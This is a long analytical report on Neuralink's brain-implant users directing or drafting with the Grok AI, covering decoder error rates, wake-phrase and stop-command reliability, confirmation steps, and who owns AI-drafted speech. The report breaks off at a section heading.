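# A Paralysed User, a Brain Implant and the Grok Agent: Oversight, Consent and Accountability

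## What Neuralink demonstrated in October 2026 and how it works

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, develops brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that record brain activity and turn it into commands, text or speech. On 29 October 2026 the company published a video in which Kenneth Schock, a volunteer in one of its clinical trials, gave a task to an AI agent without typing or speaking aloud. Schock has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, so people with it lose movement and often speech. He imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" and then what he wanted, and the agent carried it out on his computer. An AI agent takes a task in words and works through the steps itself; this one was Grok, made by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

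Anyone who gives a task to an agent at an ordinary desk can intervene crudely by taking back the mouse or closing the laptop. A person with advanced ALS may be able to do neither. How can such a person confirm what an agent is about to do, correct it, or stop it once it has started? What would they need to know before agreeing to use it? Who is accountable for the mistakes? Neuralink has published little about these questions, so most of the evidence has to come from comparable systems. This report starts with the demonstration, partly because some people have described it in stronger terms than the company has.

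### Three days at Schock's home

Neuralink's engineers built and tested most of what the video shows during a 72-hour session in Schock's home, according to Antipov's *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего* (2026). They watched Schock use the implant in daily life, took comments from him and his family, and changed the software on the spot. The fullest but most heavily hyped account, 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), lists eight prototypes from the session and dates it to a few days before the video. That date looks wrong, since Antipov says engineers refined some of the prototypes over the following weeks.

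Most of the prototypes are for speech and don't use Grok. Bloom, Neuralink's phone app for the speech software, can now feed Schock's synthetic voice directly into an iPhone call. He used Bloom to call his wife and to order a coffee in a café. A special keyboard lets him dictate into any app on the phone. A live display shows how strong the implant's signals are and where they arise, so he can try different ways of imagining a word and see which registers best.

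Neuralink has disclosed very little about the Grok prototype that made the headlines. Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, a short report based on the company's post on X, says that users start a Grok agent by mentally saying a phrase together with the task, and that engineers tested this successfully on a participant. 凤凰网 reports that Grok opened YouTube. This was a low-risk task for a first demonstration, because Schock would have lost only a few seconds if Grok had opened the wrong site.

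Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, reports that Neuralink modestly calls this an early demonstration of how people might work with AI through a BCI, and Antipov likewise describes an experimental prototype. Taken as an early demonstration, the video shows that the whole chain from imagined speech to an action on the computer can work, presumably with the developers close by. It gives no basis for estimating how often the chain works.

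### From imagined speech to an action on the computer

Several separate pieces of technology stand between the imagined sentence and the open web page, and they fail in different ways.

In ALS, the route from brain to muscle fails, but the ability to form sentences can survive. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* that Schock received Neuralink's wireless N1 implant in January 2026. When he tries to say a word, or imagines saying it, the implant picks up the signals that his brain still sends towards his tongue and larynx. The word "thought" in the headlines is rather loose, because using the implant takes a deliberate mental act, such as trying to pronounce a word or imagining the movement of a finger. Darth Sahara notes that the implant does not pick up stray thoughts or memories.

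Implants can lose signal. 江流川 (2026) recounts in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that in an earlier Neuralink trial some of the electrode threads pulled back and the number of useful recording channels fell, and that the company then adjusted its algorithms to compensate. A user would probably notice the loss only indirectly, as worse performance in every later step that relies on the signal.

Next, software has to detect whether Schock is trying to speak. Before the October work, he started and stopped the speech software with a button. The engineers replaced the button with speech-intent detection, which Neuralink calls neural voice activity detection. It monitors the signals continuously, switches the decoder on when he seems to be trying to speak, and switches it off when the attempt ends. The detector can switch the decoder on while he is at rest, a kind of false activation that researchers at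 Stanford have studied experimentally. It can also miss a real attempt or cut off the end of a sentence. For commands, cutting off the end may be the most serious failure, because "delete the messages from Tuesday" would become "delete the messages", which is still a valid command. The reporters treat speech-intent detection as a separate prototype, and none of them mentions whether the Grok command used it or still needed the button.

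The speech decoder is software that turns the brain activity into words. In Schock's case it first produces phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, and then builds words from them. Comparable systems use a language model at this second stage. *A Lost Voice Regained* describes a decoder in which such a model ranks candidate sentences by how likely they are. 江流川 points out that a language model can use context to repair a mistake, but can also complete a sentence in a way the person never meant. Because the result is fluent, the user and anyone nearby may not notice the error as they would in a garbled sentence, and an agent would act on it just the same.

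The wake phrase, "Hey Neuralink", marks the next words as a command. Neuralink could have built this in two ways. The software might decode everything Schock says and search the text for the phrase, or a separate detector might look only for the phrase's neural pattern. Antipov says the program recognises the brain activity, converts it into a command and passes the request to the agent, which fits both designs. If the software searches decoded text, the decoder's errors also affect detection of the wake phrase, and a chat about Neuralink with a visitor could conceivably trigger the agent. A separate detector would have its own rates of false and missed triggers, which someone would have to measure.

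Grok appears to receive a request in words. Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) reports in its headline that the company connected the human brain to Grok, which is true in roughly the sense that a keyboard connects someone's fingers to a search engine.

Grok then has to interpret the request, break it into steps and operate the computer. Even if the words are correct, the agent may choose the wrong one of two similar files, stop halfway or do more than the user asked.

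In a decoding error, the system gets the user's words wrong. In an agent error, the words are right, but the agent misunderstands them or acts badly on them. If Schock tries to message Dan and the message goes to Stan, either the decoder wrote "Stan" and the agent followed the text, or the decoder wrote "Dan" and the agent picked the wrong contact. The result is the same, so Schock cannot tell which error occurred unless the system shows him the decoded command or keeps a record of it. A false activation is a third kind of failure, in which the system may decode his words correctly but treat something he said to his wife as a command.

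A crude model shows how the links combine. Write *t* for the probability that the trigger works, *d* for the probability that the command decodes correctly, and *a* for the probability that the agent properly carries out a correct command. The task then goes as intended with probability

*t* × *d* × *a*

and if each factor is 95%, the product is about 86%. This assumes that any decoding error ruins the task, which is too pessimistic, because an agent that runs on a language model will often guess the right website from a mangled name. The same guessing has a cost, though. A nonsensical command that would have failed harmlessly in older software can become a real action. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without test data, and Neuralink has released none for the agent.

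### The decoder figures

The speech decoder is the only link for which Neuralink has given numbers, which it released on 28 October, the day before the video. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8% and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Nader Pouratian, who leads the study, presented the data at the 2026 annual meeting of NEALS, a consortium of ALS researchers.

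Word error rate counts the wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words the user meant to say. With *S* wrong words, *D* missing words and *I* added words in a text of *N* intended words, it is

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

A rate of 5.8% means about one error in every 17 words, or roughly four a minute at the speed Neuralink reports. This is good for conversation, since a listener can usually work out what was meant.

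For commands, a more useful measure is how often the whole sentence is correct. If errors fell independently on each word, a five-word command would be error-free about 74% of the time (0.942 to the fifth power) and a ten-word command about 55% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in a few bad sentences, so the true share of error-free commands is probably higher, and many errors would do no harm. But the word error rate gives every word the same weight. 江流川 gives the example of a patient trying to report chest pain or refuse a treatment, where one wrong word could change everything. In a command to an agent, an error in a name, an amount or the word "not" could have the same effect.

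There are further reasons for caution about the 75 words. Neuralink has not published a full paper. 江流川 observes that nobody outside the company knows whether 75 is a peak or an average, whether the participant was reading out sentences that the researchers had set, or how accurate the decoder is in free conversation. The last two could matter a good deal. Casey Harrell, who has ALS and uses a speech BCI from a different research group, got over 99% of words right in controlled tests, while in use he rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct, according to UC Davis Health (2026). (Words and sentences are different units, so these two numbers are not directly comparable, but they show how much depends on what one counts.)

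The speed is not unprecedented either. In 2023 a Stanford team reported 62 words a minute with a 23.8% error rate on a vocabulary of the same size, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco reported 78 words a minute. 江流川, who cites both results, warns against ranking the systems because their electrodes, vocabularies and tests differed. If Neuralink's 5.8% error rate is confirmed, the improvement over 2023 is in accuracy.

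Neuralink did not name the participant, and there are reasons to doubt it was Schock, the second participant in the VOICE trial. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes the third, a man named Terry, whom Neuralink introduced in September 2026 and whose device has 3,000 recording channels. Schock's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and his first weeks with it came early in the year, about nine months before the company announced a first-week record. This suggests the participant was Terry or someone more recent, but it is far from conclusive, because the company may have held the number back for the conference. Either way, the 5.8% is not a reliable error rate for Schock's commands to Grok. His rate could be higher or lower, and the October visit changed his software.

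### Steering a cursor and handing over a task

Neuralink's earlier demonstrations mostly showed people controlling cursors. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive the company's implant, became known for moving a pointer on a screen with his mind. In March 2024 he was playing chess and Civilization VI that way. The usual measure of cursor control is bits per second, which combines the speed and accuracy with which someone hits targets on a screen. Able-bodied people with a mouse manage 8 to 10, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several Neuralink participants have exceeded this range.

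The user makes every step himself when he works with a cursor. He moves left a little, sees where the pointer has gone, corrects, clicks, and looks again. A wrong click usually takes only one correction to fix, but the process is tiring. 凤凰网 estimates that a single task can take dozens of these steps, or even a hundred, with the user watching throughout. Handing the task to an agent replaces them all with one sentence. This is a large gain for someone who finds each step an effort, and it needs no additional electrodes.

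A cursor stays more or less where it is if the user stops steering, his attention wanders, or the signal drops out. An agent, by contrast, continues until it finishes, fails, or receives an instruction to stop. To interrupt it, the user has to produce a new signal in time, and the software has to recognise it.

At 75 words a minute, saying "Hey Neuralink, stop" takes about two and a half seconds, not counting any delay in the decoder or the agent. An agent can click several times in that period. This hardly matters if it is opening YouTube, but the command could come too late if it is sending a message or confirming a purchase.

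There are intermediate arrangements. Grok had earlier drafted replies for another Neuralink participant, Bradford Smith, and a user can read a draft before it is sent. An agent could allow similar review by pausing before consequential steps. A fast cursor might also help, because a user who can click as quickly as an able-bodied person could press an on-screen stop button if the software lets him control the pointer while the agent works. It is unclear whether Schock's system allows this.

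### How far Schock depends on the implant

The evidence does not show that Grok took over the operating system or that the man had no other means of control, though a common description of the video includes both claims.

凤凰网 writes that Grok takes over the screen automatically, a dramatic description of what any computer-operating agent does when it moves through windows and clicks. Controlling the operating system would involve more, such as being able to change settings, install software or reach every file and account. Opening YouTube requires only a browser window. Some of the confusion may come from the iPhone work, where the engineers used low-level iOS interfaces for the dictation keyboard, a separate prototype.

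The second half is harder to assess because the published accounts of Schock's physical condition are thin and partly inconsistent. According to a heading in 凤凰网's article, he has been paralysed for seven years, but according to an earlier passage, he was diagnosed with ALS seven years ago. These are different claims, because ALS usually takes away movement gradually.

凤凰网 describes a physical switch that Schock had to press by hand before and after speaking. If this is accurate, he had at least a little usable movement until shortly before the demonstration. The other reporters mention only that he had to start and stop the software, or press a button, which may have been on a screen. In that case, he could have clicked it with a cursor that he steered through the implant. BASENOR's *Neuralink's ALS Patient Kenneth Can Think to Speak Again*, a post on a vendor's blog and therefore weak evidence,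 describes him controlling a computer and editing video within weeks of receiving the device. Such a cursor would give him a second way to communicate when the speech decoder gets words wrong, but both would fail if the implant's battery ran down or the wireless link dropped.

Schock, who has ALS, also has family around him, and they gave the engineers comments. According to 凤凰网, the coffee was the first he had ordered without somebody else passing on his words. He must therefore have had some way of making himself understood to that person, though the article does not explain how. Eye trackers, which let a person pick out letters by looking at them, are a standard aid for people with ALS. Schock may well have used one, but no account of the demonstration mentions it. His enrolment in the trial does not show how much he can move either, because TrialX lists the VOICE study as covering both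 tetraplegia (loss of movement in all four limbs) and tetraparesis (weakness in them).

The hardest case would be a person with no usable movement, no reliable eye control and nobody in the room, who could communicate only through the implant. The command, the confirmation, the correction and the order to stop would all have to pass through the same electrodes. If "archive" were decoded as "delete", the user would have to rely on the same decoder to correct the mistake. If the implant lost its signal, the user could not intervene at all, and the agent might still be running.

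Schock was probably not in this position in October 2026. Engineers and family were nearby during the visit, he seems to have had a cursor as well as speech, and he may have had some movement, but nobody has published enough to be sure. ALS also progresses, so an arrangement that relies on a finger or eye movements this year may not work for him later. It seems sensible to judge the system against the hardest case, though the demonstration did not test that case.

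### What Neuralink has not published

For the speech decoder there is at least one participant's result. For the rest of the chain Neuralink has released almost nothing that would let an outsider assess how well a user can oversee the agent. The main gaps are these:

1. *Error rates for the trigger.* How often does the agent start when Schock did not mean it to, and how often does it fail to start when he did? The answer depends on speech-intent detection as well as on the wake phrase, and for someone who uses the implant all day even a low hourly rate of false starts would add up.

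2. *Confirmation steps.* A confirmation step is a point at which the agent waits for the user's approval before acting. The engineers did build a way of correcting dictated text, in which likely alternatives appear above the iPhone keyboard and Schock selects one by thought. There is no indication that he sees or approves the text of a command before Grok receives it.

3. *A stop channel*, meaning any way for the user to halt the agent while it is acting. Schock might be able to say "stop", or click something, or ask his wife to close the computer. Neuralink has not described any of these as part of the design, nor what happens to a half-finished task when the implant disconnects.

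4. *The agent's permissions.* An agent confined to a browser window can do less damage than one with access to e-mail, saved passwords and a payment card. The YouTube example is compatible with either.

5. *Logs.* To separate a decoding error from an agent error after the event, someone needs the decoded text and a record of what the agent did, and preferably the brain signals as well. Neuralink has not disclosed whether the system keeps these, for how long, or whether Schock can see them.

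6. *Which Grok product it was.* It could have been a consumer app, a developer service or something that the engineers put together for the visit. The choice affects which safeguards apply, and also whether SpaceXAI receives the commands of a trial participant.

Some basic facts about the demonstration are missing too, including how many attempts it took, whether anyone cut the waiting time from the video, and how soon the agent begins acting after the user finishes imagining the sentence.

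The trial may not fill these gaps. VOICE is an early feasibility study with about six planned participants. Its main measure is the number of adverse events from the device or surgery in the first 12 months, and its secondary measure is speech performance. Neither would record whether an agent sent the wrong message. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists 31 October 2029 as the company's deadline for reporting results.

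## Bradford Smith's replies drafted by Grok

Another Neuralink participant, Bradford Smith, was using Grok more than a year before Schock's demonstration, and he could read its drafts before anyone else received them. Smith was the third person to receive the company's implant and the first with ALS, and he got it in November 2024, according to The Verge's *It doesn't end at Neuralink*. He cannot speak and depends on a ventilator to breathe. FOX 29's *3rd Neuralink brain implant patient able to communicate despite non-verbal ALS* describes him as unable to move anything except his eyes and the corners of his mouth. He is therefore closer than Schock probably was to being able to communicate only through the implant. He had used an eye tracker before, but it worked well only in dark rooms.

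### From the conversation to the cloned voice

Smith's implant picks up signals for intended movement, which software on his laptop uses to move a cursor. It does not decode speech. Neuralink's team first tried signals for hand movements, which worked badly. Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI* reports that the team then found tongue signals worked best for steering the cursor and a jaw clench worked best for clicking.

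With the cursor Smith can type, but in a video he posted in 2025 he said the hardest thing about ALS was thinking faster than he could type. He and Neuralink's engineers therefore built a chat app, which worked roughly like this:

1. The app listened to the conversation and passed what it heard to Grok 3, the version of the model he was using, presumably as a transcript.
2. Grok generated several possible replies.
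3. Smith read them and selected one with the cursor.
4. The software spoke the reply in a synthetic copy of his own voice, made from recordings that predate his loss of speech.

In the video, Smith gave the example of a friend who wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses. Smith picked the option that told him to get her a bouquet of carrots, and the friend heard it in Smith's voice. A voice clone copies how someone sounds but not how they would phrase things, so the friend could not have told from the sound whether Smith had typed the sentence or selected it.

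Smith and Neuralink have not explained how many options the app offered, whether he could edit one before the voice spoke it, or whether Grok had any information about him beyond the conversation in progress. It is also unclear whether the voice immediately spoke an option he clicked by mistake. This could matter because The Verge's reporter noticed that his cursor sometimes looked jittery.

Smith used Grok differently on the social network X, where he invited people to ask him anything. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that Smith gave Grok a text to turn into full answers. Here he had more time to check the result. He could have edited the drafts using on-screen shortcuts for selecting, pasting and undoing text, but nobody has reported how much he changed.

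### Responsibility and ownership

Smith said of his X replies, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft." People often take this position, for instance when a manager signs a letter that an assistant wrote. Combining a BCI with AI can make communication much faster, but Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington who studies the ethics of BCIs, told MIT Technology Review that "there is a trade-off between speed and accuracy". The magazine's concern, which Tangermann shares, was that Grok makes it harder to tell what Smith means from what the model suggests.

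Smith could be right about responsibility even if the critics are right about the blurring. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, separate responsibility for an utterance from ownership of it. A speaker's responsibility depends roughly on how much control they had and whether they could foresee the outcome, while ownership depends on whether they endorse the words as representing their views, feelings or wishes. Someone who forwards a chatbot's text without reading it is responsible for sending it, but the text may not express anything they think.

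Smith's claim to responsibility holds up fairly well. Rainey (2022), in *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, starts from the thought that users need sufficient control over what a device externalises if they are to be responsible for it. Smith had that control as long as he read the drafts. He also knew that the AI made mistakes, since he called the chat app "not perfect". (Whether a court would hold him responsible is a separate matter.)

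Ownership is harder to establish, as one of the X replies shows. It included the claim that Smith was "typing this straight from my brain", which is at best half true of a text that Grok had drafted. It also credited his cursor control to weeks of training with "imagined hand and jaw movements". In his own account, the hand movements had worked badly and the tongue had solved the problem, but the reply didn't mention the tongue. These are small errors, and Smith may have written some of those words himself. But a reader cannot tell whether he remembered it that way, simplified it, or left a plausible sentence of Grok's uncorrected. His statement that he is responsible for the content doesn't settle this, because he would be responsible in all three cases.

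### When choosing counts as saying

Choosing from a list can be a way of saying something. A guest who is offered tea or coffee and says "tea" gives their own answer, even though someone else drew up the list. Smith also stores favourite phrases and film quotations in his text-to-speech app so that he can join in when a conversation moves fast, and he picked those words out earlier for that purpose. Grok's options are different because he first sees the sentence moments before his voice speaks it.

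A reasonable test is whether Smith would have rejected an option that misrepresented him. This fits *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, which draws on an account that ties ownership of an action to the person's reasons for performing it. The carrot suggestion seems to pass. Grok came up with it, but Smith judged it funny and suitable for his friend, and he later told the story with evident pleasure. The friend may have given him too much credit for the joke, but that is a much smaller problem than attributing to him an opinion he does not hold.

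The test is harder to apply when the speaker has no settled answer yet. Maslen and Rainey call this a "hazy intention", where someone means to agree or object but finds the exact words only while speaking. Most conversation is probably like this. Smith would find his words while reading Grok's suggestions, so there may be no earlier, fully formed sentence to check his choice against. In *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024) suggest that people using speech decoders with built-in language models may accept a sentence that is only close to what they meant as what they meant, and that this could influence how they think and see themselves. Grok writes whole replies, so it seems to have more room to influence the user.

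How closely Grok's drafts need to match what Smith would have said depends on the subject. He loses very little if a gift suggestion is only a rough match. But a list of chatbot-drafted replies would be a poor way to ask him whether to continue life-sustaining treatment. Even if he sincerely endorsed the reply he chose, the wording of the options might have led him to endorse it. It would be safer to ask him a plain yes-or-no question, ask it again in the opposite form, and let him type anything he wanted to add.

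### When the wanted answer is not on the list

If Grok offered nothing suitable, Smith had to write the reply himself. The Verge's reporter watched him do this later in 2025, with an app that predicted some of the words. He took one minute and 17 seconds to answer that he thought he used the implant mostly "to talk to people either in person or on the phone". The answer was 16 words long, so he was writing about 12 words a minute. That is somewhat faster than typing by eye gaze, which *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* says is usually below 10 words a minute. Saying the same answer aloud at an ordinary speed takes five to eight seconds.

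A simple calculation shows how strongly this favours the list. Write *w* for the time Smith needs to write a reply, *r* for the time he needs to read the options and click, and *p* for the probability that the list contains something he is content to say. With the list, his average time per reply is

*r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

which is shorter than *w* whenever *p* is greater than *r*/*w*. If reading takes ten seconds (a guess) and writing takes 77, the list saves time on average as long as about one list in eight contains an acceptable reply. An app could therefore make Smith much faster while usually failing to offer what he wanted to say.

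The same figures explain the pressure on Smith to settle for a near miss. Once he has read the list, choosing a near miss takes one click, while giving the exact answer takes another 77 seconds, by which time the others may be talking about something else. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that people with limited physical input may accept a suggestion quickly but need disproportionate effort to reject or edit it. In another study it cites, some users of speech aids were willing to give up some authorship for speed when time was short, while others worried about authenticity. Smith's clicks alone would not show how often he settled for something close enough, so someone would have to ask him afterwards, reply by reply, what he would have said with unlimited time.

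Klein's trade-off is therefore real, but typing also loses some accuracy, because a person who writes 12 words a minute will tend to drop qualifications, leave out jokes or stay silent. Smith said the app "keeps me in the conversation", and a timely but slightly inexact reply may represent him better than an exact one that comes too late.

A model trained on Smith's own messages might do better. In *Ethical issues raised by incorporating personalized language models*, Klein, Kinsella and colleagues put six hypothetical cases to people with neurodegenerative diseases, in 15 interviews and 51 online surveys. The participants thought that personalising a model would affect their identity and could help or harm their relationships, and privacy was important to them. Weinberg, who has used speech aids full-time for over a decade, trained a model on seven months of his own recorded messages and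 used its suggestions daily for three months. The model imitated his multicultural way of talking well. But he had avoided swearing and certain jokes while the app was recording, and he then removed expressions that he did not want a model to produce on its own, so its suggestions were tamer than his own speech. It also sometimes brought up intimate details in the wrong company. This is one person's experience, and he types on a full keyboard, so rejecting a suggestion takes him far less effort than it would take Smith.

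It may help more to let the user supply the idea. Weinberg and colleagues describe KwickChat, an existing system that builds sentences from a few keywords. They also cite research in which people's sense of owning an AI-written text grew mainly with their influence over it, while personalisation alone did little. With keywords, Smith could have supplied the idea for the joke by typing "carrots" and let Grok write the rest of the sentence, though this would have taken more effort than a single click.

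### One owner for the implant and the chatbot

At the time, Elon Musk controlled Neuralink, X and the company that made Grok. Tangermann asks whether this could have let him influence Smith's answers, but offers no evidence that it did, and none has come from elsewhere.

The concern is plausible. Weinberg and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which opinionated writing assistants changed both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards. Any chatbot supplier could produce such a slant through its instructions to the model, or unintentionally through its choice of training data. Common ownership adds a motive when the conversation is about the owner's companies. On X, a participant in Neuralink's trial was answering the public's questions about Neuralink's implant with drafts from a chatbot under the same control. Anyone who wanted to know how well the device worked had good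 reason to care which sentences were his own.

The replies are weak evidence either way. The one about typing from his brain was enthusiastic, but it also compared his early cursor to a "drunk mouse", which is unlike advertising copy. Smith thanked Musk publicly, and the title of his video credited Musk with making him talk again. Gratitude for the implant is enough to explain this, since he could now communicate outdoors. He also had other tools. His voice clone came from ElevenLabs, a separate company, and Tangermann mentions ChatGPT among the tools he relied on. He could also always type.

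To test whether Grok's replies favoured its owner, researchers could give the same recorded conversations to Grok and several other models. Raters who didn't know which model wrote each option could then score how favourable it was to Musk's companies. The researchers would also need the options Smith rejected, because a slanted list might have had no effect if he routinely passed over the slanted replies. If every option was slanted, even a mild slant might have had a large effect. Neither Neuralink nor Grok's maker has released such records.

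### From a draft to an action

The app Smith used stayed silent unless he acted, a safeguard that followed almost automatically from its design. Maslen and Rainey identify the same feature in predictive texting, where the software may change words but the message goes out only when the writer presses send. They contrast this with continuous synthetic speech, which has no drafting stage, and argue that users of such systems would need a way to veto an utterance while it is under way. They think a veto becomes more valuable as a machine handles more of the process.

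An agent like Schock's could finish an action before the user has judged it. This may matter little when the user cares only about the result, as people often do. In Maslen and Rainey's example, the user of a brain-controlled wheelchair may not mind which path it takes across the room and may be glad to leave the steering to the machine. Much computer work is similar, and few people care which menu an agent opens. But some intermediate steps on a computer, such as sending a message or making a payment, can have lasting effects, which a wheelchair's route usually does not.

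The obvious remedy is a confirmation step like the one in the chat app. This takes time, and *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* notes that "go" and "veto" commands delay a speech device's output too. The user would also see only a description of what the agent is going to do, whereas Smith, when he read one of Grok's drafts, saw the exact words his friend would hear. If Smith asked an agent to order the bouquet, the screen might say "order flowers for Saturday", and he could approve that without knowing that the agent had the wrong address, had the wrong Saturday, or had left out the carrots.

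## Starting and stopping by thought: the Stanford inner-speech experiment

An agent that waits for approval or halts on command has to separate the user's instructions from everything else he says, hears or thinks. A keyboard does this almost automatically, because thinking about a key doesn't press it, but an implant in the speech areas of the brain may pick up words the user only thinks. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested how much unintended speech such an implant can pick up and tried two ways to prevent it.

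### Imagined and attempted speech

Inner speech means saying words silently to oneself, while attempted speech means trying to say them aloud, even if the mouth barely moves. The Stanford-led team compared the two in four people. Three had ALS: a 68-year-old woman with partial use of her limbs (T12 in the paper), a 45-year-old man with no useful limb movement (T15), and a 33-year-old man who depended on a ventilator and could move only his eyes (T17). The fourth, a 52-year-old woman (T16), had a brainstem stroke about 19 years before joining the trial. Each had two to six arrays of 64 electrodes in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement.

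The participants attempted, imagined, heard and silently read seven short words, and software guessed each word from their brain signals. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For T12, the software was right 97.9% of the time when she attempted the words aloud and 72.6% when she imagined making the movements. For T16, it did better with words she listened to (92.1%) than with words she attempted (80.0%), so electrodes that pick up a command can also pick up words the user hears, such as a visitor's conversation.

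An imagined word produces roughly the same pattern as the attempted word, only weaker. In one of T12's arrays the patterns for different imagined words were about half as far apart as those for attempted words. There is also a second difference, which the paper calls the motor-intent dimension. Treat the measurements from an array as a point in a space with one axis per measurement, and write *c*ₐ for the average point over all attempted words and *c*ᵢ for the average over all imagined ones. The motor-intent dimension is the direction

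(*c*ₐ − *c*ᵢ) / ‖*c*ₐ − *c*ᵢ‖

and a point's position along it indicates whether the person is trying to speak, more or less regardless of the word. When the team removed this direction from the data, the software still recognised the words about as well but more often confused attempts with imaginings. T17 showed the same separation, although his attempts produced no visible movement. This is encouraging for the hardest case, a user who can communicate only through the implant.

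Whole imagined sentences were much harder to decode than single words. With a 50-word vocabulary, real-time word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33% for three participants. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, they ranged from 26% to 54% for the two people tested, in sessions of 15 to 29 sentences. The participants still preferred inner speech because it took less effort. An agent acting directly on these decoded sentences would often receive the wrong command.

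### Words the participants did not mean to send

A decoder trained only on attempted speech decoded inner speech better than chance in all three participants tested. The team therefore checked whether inner speech could also be decoded during tasks in which participants had not been told to use it.

T12 memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Software using signals from the speech area could partly identify the arrows she was holding in memory, presumably because she was repeating "up, right, up" to herself. It could not do this when she had only one arrow or a drawn line to remember. In another task, T15 and T16 silently counted coloured shapes on a screen. A decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on.

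The decoder was much worse at reading free thought. When the team asked T15 and T16 to think of things such as a favourite film quotation, it produced mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. This evidence gives no reason to worry that the implant will transcribe a train of thought. But when they asked T15 to clear his mind, the decoder still produced an average of 5.8 words per trial. These words would be a nuisance in a speech app, and an agent might try to interpret them.

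### Two safeguards

Researchers usually train decoders on attempted speech alone. For the first safeguard, the team added imagined sentences to the training data and labelled them all as silence. In tests on recorded data, the decoder remained about as accurate on attempted speech and produced almost nothing from imagined speech. The team has not shown that this works in live use.

The method also suits only a user who gives commands by attempting to speak. If Schock only imagines saying "Hey Neuralink", as 凤凰网 reports, a decoder trained this way would discard his commands along with his private thoughts. If he is actually trying to say the words, it could help him a good deal.

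The second safeguard was a password that the user only thinks. The team chose "chittychittybangbang" because it has an unusual sequence of sounds and people rarely say it. T12 saw sentences on a screen and imagined saying them. If a sentence had an asterisk in front of it, she was to imagine the password first. The software suppressed all output unless it detected the password.

The software responded correctly in 79 of 80 trials, or 98.75% (95% confidence interval 93.23% to 99.97%). The team counted a trial as a success if the software opened in one of the 40 trials with the password or stayed shut in one of the 40 without it, so 98.75% is the overall accuracy, not the share of passwords recognised. The paper does not specify whether the one failure was a missed password or an opening without one, so readers cannot calculate the two error rates separately. All the trials came from one person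 on one day.

The team built the language model to assume a 50% chance that a sentence would begin with the password. That matched the test, but in daily life almost no sentence would begin with a wake phrase, and a more realistic probability would probably reduce false openings and increase misses. The system also detected the password much more accurately than it decoded the sentence that followed, where T12's word error rate was 43.45% on a 50-word vocabulary.

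### False and missed activations

A wake phrase can cause false activations, and it can also fail to start the agent when the user means to. In *Keyword Spotting Using Human Electrocorticographic Recordings*, Milsap, Collard and colleagues (2019) held neural keyword detection to the same standard as the wake words in voice assistants, which is a fast response with few false activations.

To see how false activations add up, suppose the software processes 2,000 utterances a day and wrongly detects the wake phrase in 0.1% of them (both numbers are invented). The agent then starts without being asked about twice a day, and if the errors are independent, only about one day in seven passes without a false start. If the software also reacts to sentences the user hears or thinks, the 2,000 might have to include those too.

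The password test was far too small to establish a rate this low. As a rule of thumb, an event that never happens in *n* trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Even if none of T12's 40 trials without the password had opened the system, the true rate could have been 7.5%, or 150 false starts a day in the example. To show that a wake phrase misfires no more than once a month at 2,000 utterances a day, a developer would need about 180,000 utterances without a misfire, or 90 days of use, which could not fit into a 72-hour visit.

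There is better evidence on speech-intent detection, the step before the wake phrase. In *Don't put words in my mouth*, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on brain recordings of five epilepsy patients producing syllables, then tested them on recordings of the same patients listening to someone else. On average, the decoders wrongly classified 36.57% of the heard syllables as the patient's own speech when trained on syllables spoken aloud, and 27.71% when trained on mimed ones. Individual results ranged from about 1% to almost 99%. The patients could speak normally and the team tested syllables rather than sentences, so the figures do not apply directly to someone like Schock, but they suggest that a decoder that performs well in a quiet room might perform badly when other people are talking.

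Training can prevent many false activations. *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex* (Silva, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system tested with two people who had lost their speech after strokes. The system learned from examples of reading and listening as well as speaking, and a second model checked each detected attempt before a third decoded the word. It detected 95.6% of one participant's attempts to speak and 98.0% of the other's. Reading and listening caused no false activations in about 63 minutes, and the only false activation in the main test came from a laugh. Without the additional training and the second model, one participant had as many as one false activation every 27.2 seconds during long stretches of reading, listening or remembering.

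This is a strong result for an hour of testing, but by the same rule of thumb it is compatible with nearly three false activations an hour. That would be too many for an agent with access to somebody's e-mail. Adding a wake phrase to such a detector would reduce the number, and a confirmation step would turn most of the remaining false starts into unwanted questions on a screen.

Developers can usually trade missed commands for false ones by changing how confident the software must be before it reacts. Starting and stopping an agent need different settings. A missed start delays the user by a few seconds, but a false start may delete one of his files, so the wake phrase should be hard to trigger. "Stop" should be easy to trigger, because an unnecessary halt is a small annoyance and a missed one could be serious. If Neuralink uses one threshold for both, that threshold is probably wrong for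 at least one of them.

### When the command to stop fails

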